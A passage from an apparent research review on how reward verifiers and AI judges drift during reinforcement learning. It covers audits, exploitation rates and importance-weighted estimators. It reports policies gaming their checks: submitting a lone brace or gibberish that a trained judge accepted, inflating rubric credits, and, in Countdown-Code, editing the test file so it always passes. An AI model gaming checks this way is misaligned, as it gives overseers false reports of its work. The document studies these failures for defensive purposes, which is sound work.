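With the weak judge, the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were trained in medicine with the weak judge, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, even though these policies wrote better answers by the panel's standard.

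The exploitation rate resembles one minus precision, but it counts only new credits, so it can rise while the FPR stays constant. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 50 new criteria in every 25-step window. If the policy also learns to satisfy 80 criteria in an early window, the exploitation rate is 38%. If it learns only 27 in a late window, because it has already learned the easy ones, the rate is 65%, even though the judge may be no more likely than before to credit an unmet criterion.

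The reward curves are evidence that this is not the whole explanation. In both runs with the weak judge, the judge's reward rose sharply while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. With p roughly constant, a widening gap means the judge's FPR, its recall or both rose. Higher recall could account for only a limited part of the increase, because false negatives made up 6.8% of medical criteria and 4.4% of science criteria at the start.

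Yang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but measured this gap on benchmarks that differed from the training data. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score kept rising, reaching 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points.

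The decline was steeper on ResearchQA, the science benchmark. Between steps 400 and 600, the reference score averaged 50.4% and the gap averaged 37.2 points. If all criteria have positive weights, the lower bound above implies that the training judge credited at least about 75% of what the reference judge rejected (its FPR). In the audit by Mahmoud and colleagues, false positives were 19.8% of all science criteria before training. The corresponding share between these steps was at least 37%, although the policy and rubrics were different.

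A third measurement suggests that the policy's answers got worse too, not just the judge's accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts every 50 steps, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and kept nearly all of its gain. But each main configuration had only one training run, so the size of the difference between the judges could be partly due to chance.

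### More of the same mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues also asked whether the policy was finding new weaknesses. For every new credit that the panel unanimously rejected, GPT-5.4 described the structure of the judge's mistake in one sentence, without mentioning the subject. A smaller model then sorted these descriptions into a fixed set of categories.

The judges' false acceptances fell into three broad groups of almost equal size. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. In 34.6%, it treated something implied or missing as stated. In 29.4%, it matched too loosely, for example by accepting a related concept or an answer on the right general topic. These proportions barely changed during training and were similar across both subjects and both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many false acceptances.

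An early audit could therefore have identified the main types of mistake but not predicted how common they would become. The categories are broad, though, so a policy could have found a new phrase that made the judge infer missing content without creating a new category of mistake.

### A stopping signal without a judge

Calculating the exploitation rate requires three frontier models to grade every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues introduced a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. It compares how the policy writes when given the rubric with how it writes when given only the question.

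At each checkpoint, the policy receives the rubric in its instructions and writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The policy then assigns a probability to each of these answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. For a prompt x, a rubric C and an answer y, the gap is

Δ = average of [log πₜ(y | x) − log πₜ(y | x, C)] / length of y

The average gap, Δ, is normally negative because the policy is more likely to write these answers when it can see the rubric. The size of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's output distributions with and without the rubric. As Δ approaches zero, the policy's answers without the rubric become more like those it would write with it.

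This is useful only if the answers written with the rubric remain good throughout training. The team checked this in the two runs with the weak judge. The panel gave these answers an average reward of 0.81 in medicine and 0.67 in science, and neither figure changed much. At every checkpoint, these answers scored far above those written without the rubric. A shrinking gap therefore meant that the answers written without the rubric were becoming more like a fixed set of good ones.

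In all four main runs, Δ correlated strongly with the panel's reward, at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both improve over most of a run will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence that Δ tracks the panel's reward. Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run. With the weak judges, both peaked in the middle of training, while the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end, so someone watching only that reward would have had no reason to stop earlier.

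Choosing the checkpoint with the highest Δ worked well for the larger medical policies too. Across all three sizes, its panel reward was at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for the checkpoint with the highest training reward. Stopping late reduced panel reward only slightly, because that reward was fairly flat around its peak, but the loss on HealthBench was more noticeable.

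Δ can help a team decide when to stop or look more closely, but it doesn't estimate the FPR or recall. It also requires a written rubric, and the team needs a few more checkpoints to confirm that a peak has passed.

### A sudden failure in mathematics

With rubrics, the errors built up gradually. In mathematics, Huang and colleagues saw a verifier work normally for hundreds of steps and then fail.

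They first tested three common rule checkers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons at length. All three had a precision above 99%, but their recall fell as low as 78% on the hardest dataset. To recover the correct answers that were rejected, they built a hybrid verifier, in which a judging model rechecks every answer that the rule checker rejects. The table gives the precision and recall of some candidate judges on these rejected answers alone, averaged over four datasets.

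| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, without further training | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| The same model after training as a verifier | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Precision looks low here because the rule checker has already accepted the easy correct answers. Overall, a hybrid verifier had precision above 98% and recall about 3 percentage points higher than the rule checker's.

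The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with different verifiers. At each saved checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 prompts from the training data and had GPT-4o judge the policy's answers. With the rule checker alone, or with the hybrid that used the untrained judge, the training reward stayed close to the reward based on GPT-4o's judgments. Adding the untrained judge also raised the policy's best average score on six benchmarks from 55.1 with the rule checker alone to 58.3.

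The specially trained judge had scored higher than its untrained version on precision and recall. But at about step 450, its rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's, and the policy's benchmark accuracy then collapsed. The policy had started to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text, and the judge accepted these as correct.

This gap can only have come from false positives, because false negatives would have pushed the training reward below the reference reward. The initial audit had measured the judge on real attempts to solve problems, so it contained little or no information about answers consisting of a brace, which the policy had no reason to write at the start of training.

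Huang and colleagues later tested such tricks with 13 types of deceptive answer on about 470 problems. Training the judge had made it more vulnerable to most of the types they highlight. Deceptive opening phrases, for instance, fooled it 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7% before training. Gibberish fooled it less often after training (10.6%, down from 20.8%), yet the policy exploited gibberish in the run with the trained judge and not in the run with the untrained one. A test with deceptive answers can therefore reveal a weakness without predicting whether a policy will exploit it.

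### When the policy supplies the answer key

In a study by He and colleagues, the verifier changes as the policy changes. For each problem, the policy writes several answers, usually eight, and the most common final answer becomes the answer key. Every answer that matches it receives a reward of 1.

If the most common answer is right, all the rewards for that problem are correct. If it is wrong, the verifier accepts it and rejects any correct answers. Suppose three of eight answers agree on a wrong result, one is correct, and the other four are wrong in different ways. The verifier wrongly accepts three and wrongly rejects one, so half of the rewards are still correct. Training makes the most common answer more frequent, and once all eight answers agree on the wrong result, every reward is wrong.

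Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. Both false positives and false negatives lower this share, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. False positives probably came to dominate, because once the policy's answers to a question all agree, there are no minority answers left to reject.

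He et al. varied the training settings and found that nearly all led eventually to the same decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps. The number of training problems made a larger difference. Training on 512 or more problems caused a collapse within 600 steps, but training on 32 or 128 did not. Their explanation is that a policy can memorize its answers to a few problems without changing much elsewhere. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 32 problems was only 0.057 nats from its starting point, about half as far as the one trained on 512.

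The share of correct rewards can recover after falling. In another experiment, the policy judged its own answers to an arithmetic puzzle in which it had to reach a target number. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising. An audit at step 200 alone would have made the run look worse than it was.

### How long a policy takes to find a bias

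Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge to determine when exploitation began. Their training reward was the judge's normal score plus a 0.5 bonus if the answer had a certain feature, such as particular words, praise for itself, a blessing or a specific format. The average training reward therefore exceeds the average normal score by half the share of answers with that feature.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with each of the four biases. They defined the onset as the first step at which both the score gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and reported the most common result and the full range.

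The team also measured how strongly each feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in answers with a normal score above 0.5 than in the others.

| Task | Bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
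| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

The policy never exploited the other two biases, blessings in the instruction task and formats in the health task. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for the policy to find in time. Among the six biases it exploited, features that accompanied good answers generally spread sooner. This agrees with the arithmetic experiments, in which a trigger's effect depended on the quality of the answers containing it. However, six runs are a small sample for estimating a relationship.

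Once exploitation began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in five of the six runs. The exception was the format bias, probably because the policy found the format difficult to produce. When asked for it directly, the policy succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. These onset times can help a team decide how often to audit, though a natural bias may be harder to find than one with a fixed bonus.

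Researchers may be able to locate an onset without knowing the bias. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the training logs, including the answers and total scores but not the separate bonus. The agent found all six onsets, with an average error of 20 steps. It worked after training had ended, so it could compare early answers with late ones.

### Mistakes that are harder to notice

A judge's FPR may also rise because the policy improves and its remaining mistakes become harder to spot. The main evidence for this comes from outside training. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B, used as a judge, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

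They made this comparison on problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not come only from harder problems. Nearly all the judges they tried showed the same tendency in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. The judges' recall rose only slightly as the answering models improved.

The likely reason is that weak models make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves. A strong model that overlooks a case early tends to reason consistently from there, so its solution looks sound. Zhou and colleagues checked this using a separate judging model and found fewer surface errors in stronger models' answers.

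A policy usually changes less than this during training, and the judges had no answer key, so Gupta and Joshi treat a similar drift in verifiers that have an answer key as a hypothesis. If such drift does occur in training, it would be hard to distinguish from deliberate exploitation by error rates alone, because both raise the false positive rate.

### Could the policy fool the reference panel too?

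A policy that learns to deceive one language model may also deceive others, so a panel of judges may miss some of the deception. Gupta and Joshi describe research in which a policy trained against reasoning judges also fooled the stronger judge used as the reference. They also cite a finding that nine frontier judges make such similar mistakes that they provide only about two independent votes. A panel of three judges from different companies may therefore give much less protection than three independent judges would.

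Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. They used macro-F1, which averages the scores for accepted and rejected criteria and has a maximum of 100. The panel's unanimous rejections scored about 80 in both subjects, as did GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, so the panel matched the experts no better than that judge did. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The test used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so it doesn't establish how reliable the panel was on answers from a policy trained to score well with a judge.

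If the same answers fooled both the training judge and the panel, the measured rise in the exploitation rate from 39% to 65% would understate the problem. The rise could be an artefact only if the panel increasingly rejected criteria that the answers did meet. Longer answers could have caused this, because a panel member could overlook something in them, and answers to medical questions became about four times as long under the weak judge. But answers also became 2.8 times as long under the strong judge, and the same panel found no upward trend there. By both HealthBench and the self-internalization gap, the weak judge's turning point also came in the middle of training.

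Yang and colleagues defend their reference judge more generally by arguing that a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant, so it cannot make them fall while the other judge's scores rise. This is true only if the bias affects all answers equally. A judge that always undervalues bulleted lists, for example, has a fixed bias, but its scores will fall if the policy starts writing more lists. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot rule out errors that change with the policy, so they also examined the answers, which had become more repetitive and formulaic.

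The objection has little force where the reference is an answer key, as it was in the majority-vote runs, because persuasive wording cannot make a wrong answer match the key. In the mathematics run, GPT-4o was given the correct result and only had to detect that a brace did not match it.

Even a panel that applies a rubric perfectly will miss whatever the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when they didn't, mainly because the new answers were longer, less relevant and less accurate. Most of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, and the policy had learned to include more of them. An audit of the judge's verdicts on individual criteria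 would not have detected this decline.

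## A training run in which false positives did not grow

Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports training runs in which the verifier was a test suite known to accept wrong programs. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives did not rise steadily, and after 400 steps it was about the same as at the start.

### Two arms with different tests

Zhang trained small language models to write short Python programs, using GRPO with groups of eight answers. A program earned reward in one arm if it passed the original MBPP tests, while in the other it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+. Both arms used the same 250 training tasks, seeds and amount of computation, so any difference between them comes from the tests or from chance.

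The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Zhang repeated the design with two models from other families, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, and ran five seeds per arm in each family. Zhang compared the arms on 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 tasks from HumanEval+, a similar collection, and scored both arms with the extra tests.

Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the task split, the main comparisons and the thresholds for judging them before the runs. The original plan for checking labels failed twice. In a hand check of 24 apparent false positives, 8 verdicts depended on faults in the test suites. A second check did not confirm the labels of 6 of 20 programs marked as wrong. Before seeing any training results, Zhang then decided to audit every false positive in the main family instead of a sample.

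### An audit before training

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from each model and ran both test suites on them. A task's leakiness is the share of programs passing MBPP that fail MBPP+. If ten of the 16 programs pass the original tests and four of those ten fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 0.4. Leakiness equals one minus the verifier's precision on that task, measured on π₀ with MBPP+ as the reference.

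The audit predicted well which tasks would produce false positives. Across 216 tasks, the Spearman correlation between leakiness and the later false-positive share was 0.80 (1 would mean identical rankings). Controlling for task difficulty barely changed the correlation. The audit had found leaks in 77 of the 250 training tasks. On those, 45.9% of the rewarded answers during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. About half of the false positives came from just 18 tasks.

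Sixteen samples are too few to estimate leakiness for some hard tasks. If only four programs pass the original tests and none fails the extra ones, the true leakiness could still be as high as 0.60. The programs written during training exposed leaks in 74 tasks that had looked clean, although this hardly changed the estimate of the total leak.

The audit ranks tasks within a run, which is easier than predicting whether errors will grow. In the coding experiments of *SimHack* (2026), reward hacking did not necessarily take over earlier when its initial rate was higher, and the same starting policy behaved very differently under different training recipes. Zhang's correlation may be high partly because little changed during training. If the policies had discovered a new way to fool the verifier, false positives could have appeared on tasks that the audit gave no reason to suspect.

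### The false-positive share stayed flat

With the original tests, false positives made up 14.5% of the main model's rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The confidence interval for the trend included zero. The table compares the three families.

| | Qwen, 1.5B | DeepSeek, 1.3B | Llama, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between leakiness and later false-positive share | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
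| Difference in that share between leaky and other tasks (points) | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Trend in the share over 400 steps | Flat | Slight decline | Flat |
| False positives confirmed as wrong code | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

Training on the weaker tests also did little measurable harm. At step 400, the main model's pass rate on the held-out tasks was 0.20 percentage points lower after training with the original tests than after training with the extra ones. The upper 95% bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Both training conditions improved on the starting model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP. The study could not reliably detect gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points, so a small loss is possible.

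The training reward gave a different impression. It was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, although the resulting models were about equally good.

### The FPR probably rose anyway

Zhang wanted to know how much of the reward went to wrong programs, and the false-positive share of rewarded answers measures this directly. It is one minus precision, and it can stay flat while the FPR rises. If s is this share and p is again the share of correct answers, the formula for precision becomes

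FPR = s/(1 − s) · TPR · p/(1 − p)

Suppose s stays at 15% and recall is 1, while p rises from 35% to 45%. The FPR then rises from 9.5% to 14.4%.

The FPR probably also rose in these runs. The pass rate on the original tests rose in all 15 runs that used them for reward, and the false-positive share was flat in two of the three families. Recall was close to 1, since only about 1% of the programs that passed the extra tests in the other arm failed the original ones. If s and recall are roughly constant and p rises, the FPR must rise, probably because training removes the wrong programs that the tests reject and leaves those they accept. This matches the earlier calculation for a single prompt, in which precision stays constant while the FPR rises.

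A flat overall share could also hide changes on individual tasks that cancel out. Conversely, the overall share can change while the share on each task stays the same, as in the earlier example with an easy and a hard prompt. In the small multiplication task in *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026), reweighting alone raises the overall share by up to 5.7 points. Zhang's tasks seem to have been stable individually, because the correlation with the initial audit was 0.77 early in training and 0.76 late.

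### About half of the false positives were wrong code

A correct program can fail MBPP+. One task is to find the longest run of uppercase letters, but its reference solution has a bug, and 48 of the 102 extra tests have wrong expected answers. Another task specifies whole numbers, but some of its extra tests use decimals. Other correct programs failed because they were too slow for the large inputs.

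Because of cases like these, Zhang's closer audit confirmed only 47.57% of the main family's false positives as wrong code. Under earlier versions of the written rules, the share was 68.84% and then 59.91%. The 95% interval for the final figure is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the programs come from the same few tasks. The total number of false positives stayed flat, and the confirmed share was 49.1% in the first half of training and 46.0% in the second, so real errors were not increasing while faulty verdicts decreased.

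### Existing errors or learned exploitation?

The reward favoured wrong programs on some tasks. In 11.9% of the main model's groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed was a false positive. Only false positives received positive advantage in those groups, so the policy could have learned from them.

To find out whether it had, Zhang looked at 11 tasks on which a characteristic wrong output kept recurring during training. Zhang sampled new programs from the three untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the characteristic output was at least as common among these programs as among the false positives from training. (Pooling the programs from all three families, instead of averaging the families' rates, gives 7 of 11.) On one of the 9, the output appeared in 63.7% of the untrained models' false positives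 and 61.0% of the trained models'. On one of the exceptions, it rose from 50% to 94.5%.

Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. Two further checks support this. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on a single program that passed the tests. In the two model families whose final checkpoints were available, training had not detectably raised the probability of false positives relative to correct programs of similar length.

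The control with untrained models would not be enough by itself, because an error that exists before training can be exploited later. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, every phrase they tested as a trigger already appeared in at least 5% of the untrained model's answers, and some still came to dominate. Zhang's argument also depends on the share of false positives not growing during training.

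The reward structure helps explain why false positives did not grow. Within a group, a correct program and a false positive get the same advantage, so the reward does not favour the false positive. On the leakiest tasks, where correct programs were rare, false positives already made up about 95% of rewarded answers in groups with mixed rewards, so their share could hardly rise further.

### A run twice as long

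Growth might have needed more than 400 steps to appear, so Zhang did new 800-step runs of the DeepSeek and Llama models, with three seeds per arm and criteria fixed in advance. The main measure was the share of groups in which only false positives passed. Zhang would count a result as growth only if this share had a clearly positive slope, it was higher in the second half of the run than in the first, and at least one other measure also showed growth.

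None of these conditions was met. The average slope was about −0.01 points per 100 steps in both families. The DeepSeek result is stronger evidence because its test had an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama test would have missed a total rise of about four points roughly 63% of the time.

The models were still learning. The share of programs that passed both suites rose by 0.75 points per 100 steps for DeepSeek and 1.26 for Llama, or about 6 and 10 points over the whole run. The new runs used the same 250 tasks, so they don't show what would happen with other problems.

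### A larger model on longer tasks

A separate team, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), found a similar pattern in a more realistic setting. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software repositories, rewarding it for fixes that passed hidden tests. They wrote additional tests for 143 of the 512 training tasks, based on wrong fixes that had passed the original tests.

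On those 143 tasks, the new tests rejected about 19% of the passing fixes throughout the 80 training steps. In the two seeds compared, the policy trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the policy trained without them. Training with the new tests also did not detectably change scores on two held-out benchmarks.

This is weaker evidence of no growth than Zhang's study. The team built the new tests from the untrained model's mistakes, so the tests could miss a kind of mistake that appeared only during training. The run was also short, covering each task two or three times.

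### What might explain the difference

Zhang's result differs from those under rubric judges, where errors grew, but the settings also differ in several ways. The table adds other cases that help narrow down the explanation. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), for example, the policy solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code and could also edit the file that checked its solution.

| Study | Policy size | Verifier | Flaw usable on many tasks | Did errors spread? |
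|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, on MBPP | 1–1.5B | Tests | None found | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, on repositories | 9B | Tests | None reported | No |
| Egashira and colleagues, "python" flaw | 1.7B and 7B | Rule with a planted flaw | Yes | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues, trained judge | 7B | Rule plus judge | Yes | Yes |
| *Countdown-Code* | 7B | Editable tests | Yes | Yes |

A verifier's FPR can rise even when the model is small and the tasks are short. Egashira and colleagues trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on short sums, and its verifier's FPR rose to nearly 1. The repository experiment used a larger model and longer tasks, yet its FPR did not grow, at least over 80 steps.

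The kind of verifier may matter more. A test suite runs the program, so persuasive wording can't affect the result, whereas a judge may accept the same trick on almost any question. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols or generic opening phrases raised the average FPR to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. But tests provide little protection if the policy can access the file that contains them. In *Countdown-Code*, the 7-billion-parameter policy learned to make the check always return "true", and it cheated in 85% of its answers at normal sampling settings. Earlier supervised fine-tuning had shaped how it cheated.

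This suggests that the important difference is whether one flaw works on many tasks. A wrong program that passes one MBPP task's tests is usually useless for another task. Li and colleagues offer an explanation for why this matters. Suppose the policy is equally likely to give a certain wrong answer on every prompt, the verifier accepts it on a share u of prompts, and the average reward on each prompt is r. Before scaling, its advantage is 1 − r where the verifier accepts it and −r where the verifier rejects it. If an update on one prompt affects all the others equally, the average push is

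u · (1 − r) − (1 − u) · r = u − r

The answer therefore becomes more common only if the share of prompts on which the verifier accepts it exceeds the average reward. If the verifier wrongly accepts it on only a few prompts, the answer becomes less common because training penalizes it on the others.

They tested this idea on 64 multiplication problems with a network of about 100,000 parameters. They compared giving each problem a different wrong number with giving all problems the same one. In both cases, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong number per problem. GRPO reduced the average false-positive share per problem by about 10 percentage points when the wrong numbers differed, but raised it by about 66 when they were the same. In a version with exact gradients, sharing the wrong number made no difference once each problem had its own copy of the network.

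Li and colleagues hypothesize that Zhang's test suites are at the unshared end of this range. Based on their experiment, unshared errors should usually decline, but Zhang's mostly stayed flat. At high learning rates, even unshared errors grew. Nobody has yet measured how far the errors in MBPP are shared. Many of its tests might, for example, fail to catch the same mishandling of empty inputs.

Another possibility is that Zhang's policies changed too little. They gained only 2 to 3 points on held-out MBPP tasks, whereas the models in the arithmetic experiments went from about 20% to 90% correct when trained with a correct verifier. The policy in the repository experiment also improved by only a few points, so small gains could explain why false positives didn't grow in either experiment.

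Zhang's study can't separate these explanations, because all of its runs combined a test-suite verifier, a small model, short tasks, small gains and no known flaw shared across tasks. Adding a shared flaw to the MBPP tests and leaving everything else unchanged would show whether the lack of such a flaw kept false positives from increasing.

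## Reusing old labels by importance weighting

Reference verdicts are usually the most expensive part of an audit. Sampling new answers from πₜ and running the verifier on them costs little, but someone then has to judge each answer. A team that has already labelled 1,000 answers from π₀ can reuse those labels for πₜ by importance weighting, which weights each answer by how much more or less likely πₜ is than π₀ to write it.

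### The weighted estimators

For an answer y to a prompt x, the importance weight is

w = πₜ(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

An answer that πₜ writes three times as often as π₀ has a weight of 3. Let f be any quantity that depends only on the prompt and the answer, and let E₀ and Eₜ be averages over answers from π₀ and πₜ to the same mix of prompts. For each prompt,

E₀[w·f] = Σ π₀(y|x) · [πₜ(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] · f = Σ πₜ(y|x) · f = Eₜ[f]

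The π₀ terms cancel, so a weighted average over old answers equals a plain average over new ones.

The FPR is a ratio of two such averages, with f = V(1 − c) in the numerator and f = 1 − c in the denominator. With sums over the labelled answers in place of averages,

FPRₜ ≈ Σ wᵢVᵢ(1 − cᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(1 − cᵢ)

precisionₜ ≈ Σ wᵢVᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢVᵢ

Similarly, recall is Σ wᵢVᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢcᵢ. The weights also give the share of correct answers, Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ, which a team might otherwise try to infer from the pass rate. If every weight is 1, these formulas reduce to the ordinary counts of an audit.

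Statisticians call such estimators self-normalised because they divide by the sum of the weights rather than the number of answers. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) gives the general form, which works even if the weights are known only up to a constant factor. So if a policy makes all wrong answers half as common, their weights all halve and the estimated FPR stays the same. Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows.

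The verifier in the earlier example accepts 2% of ordinary wrong answers and every wrong answer that contains a certain keyword. Suppose an audit of π₀ found 800 wrong answers, 24 with the keyword and 776 without. The verifier accepted all 24 and about 16 of the others, so its FPR was 0.05. Under πₜ, the keyword appears in 49% of wrong answers instead of 3%, and the total share of wrong answers is unchanged. Each answer with the keyword therefore gets a weight of 49/3, or 16.3, and each wrong answer without it gets 51/97, or 0.53. The 24 answers with the keyword now count as 392 and the 776 without it as 408. The 16 accepted answers without the keyword count as about 8, so the weighted FPR is (392 + 8)/800 = 0.50. This is the verifier's correct FPR under πₜ, obtained without any new labels.

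### When an old label stays valid

The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the correct label for a given answer to a given prompt doesn't depend on which policy wrote the answer. This holds automatically when an answer key or test suite defines correctness. If the verifier changes, the team has to rerun it on the stored answers but can keep the reference verdicts.

The reference used for labeling has to stay fixed. In Zhang's audit of code tests, each revision of the written rules changed the share of confirmed errors, so a team couldn't safely mix labels made under different versions. If the mix of prompts has changed, each weight must also be multiplied by the ratio of its prompt's new frequency to its old one.

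To get the weights, a team only has to run both checkpoints over the stored text, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. In most covariate-shift problems, the weights are unknown. A hospital, for example, can't look up how probable an X-ray was among last year's patients. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, computed the weights for a model with a billion parameters and about 278,000 pairs of answers in around ten minutes on eight graphics processors.

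The computed probabilities can differ slightly from those that produced the answers, because many training systems generate text with one program and compute updates with another. *CoScale-RL* (2026) corrects for this difference token by token. Sampling settings such as temperature also change the probabilities, so the weights have to use each policy's actual sampling settings.

The assumption is much less likely to hold if a team describes answers by a few features instead of their full text. Suppose the only feature is whether an answer contains code. Under π₀, an answer with code might usually be a careful calculation, while under πₜ it might usually be code with an invented output, as in the "python" runs of Egashira and colleagues. Each answer would keep the same label, but the share of correct answers among those with code would be much lower under πₜ. Weighting the old labels by this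 feature would therefore make πₜ look far more accurate than it is.

The same can happen if the feature is a judge's score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) learned how a cheap judge's scores relate to GPT-5's on one model's answers, then applied this relationship to four other model configurations. It held for three of them. The fourth was designed to give confusing, low-quality answers, which were much worse than other answers with the same judge score, so the relationship overestimated their quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

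### How quickly the sample shrinks

Even with exact weights and valid labels, a few answers may end up with most of the total weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size (ESS) of n weighted answers is n if all the weights are equal and close to 1 if one answer has nearly all the weight. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives ESS/n as approximately the square of the average weight divided by the average of the squared weights.

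For long answers, log w is the sum of many small per-token differences in log-probability, so a normal distribution with variance σ² is a reasonable model. The weights must average 1 under π₀, so log w has mean −σ²/2. The average of w² is then exp(σ²), and the effective share of the sample is exp(−σ²). Under πₜ, log w has the same variance but a mean of σ²/2, which is the KL divergence of πₜ from π₀. The effective share is therefore exp(−2·KL).

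| KL divergence (nats) | σ² | Effective labels out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 905 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 368 |
| 1 | 2 | 135 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 |
| 4.5 | 9 | 0.1 |

These divergences are for whole answers, but training software often shows an average per token. For answers of 500 tokens, 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats, which reduces the effective sample size to about a third of the number of labels. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 5 nats and the effective sample size is almost zero.

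Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a less pessimistic rule: in a fairly general setting, a sample of about exp(KL) is necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. At 4.5 nats, that is about 90 answers, while the effective sample size suggests that even 1,000 are useless. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the two measures differ because the average squared weight depends heavily on rare, very large weights, while the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the weights, depends on them much less. But passing the threshold doesn't guarantee much accuracy, because in the bound that the 2026 paper restates, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes sixteen times as many labels.

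For an audit, the effective sample size should be calculated from only the answers that enter the rate being estimated, such as the wrong answers for the FPR. In the keyword example it is 97 out of 800, because the 24 answers with the keyword carry much of the weight. If the sample had happened to include 16 or 32 such answers instead, the estimated FPR would have been 0.40 or 0.57, respectively.

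That example is also unusually favourable because its weights depend only on the keyword, whereas real weights also reflect every harmless change in phrasing. Landesberg and Narayan computed weights for 4,961 answers to chat prompts. For three configurations that differed from the original in their model, instructions or answer quality, the effective share was 0.4% to 0.7%, or about 20 to 35 answers. It was only 26% even for a copy of the original configuration, whose weights should all have been 1. They suspect this was caused by differences in how the software splits text into tokens and by random variation in the commercial service that supplied the probabilities. A team that runs its own checkpoints can avoid some of this noise.

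### Answers missing from the old sample

The derivation of the weights requires π₀ to give nonzero probability to every answer that πₜ can write. Language models normally satisfy this requirement formally, because they give every possible text a probability above zero. But this helps little if π₀ makes some of πₜ's answers so unlikely that the old sample contains none of them.

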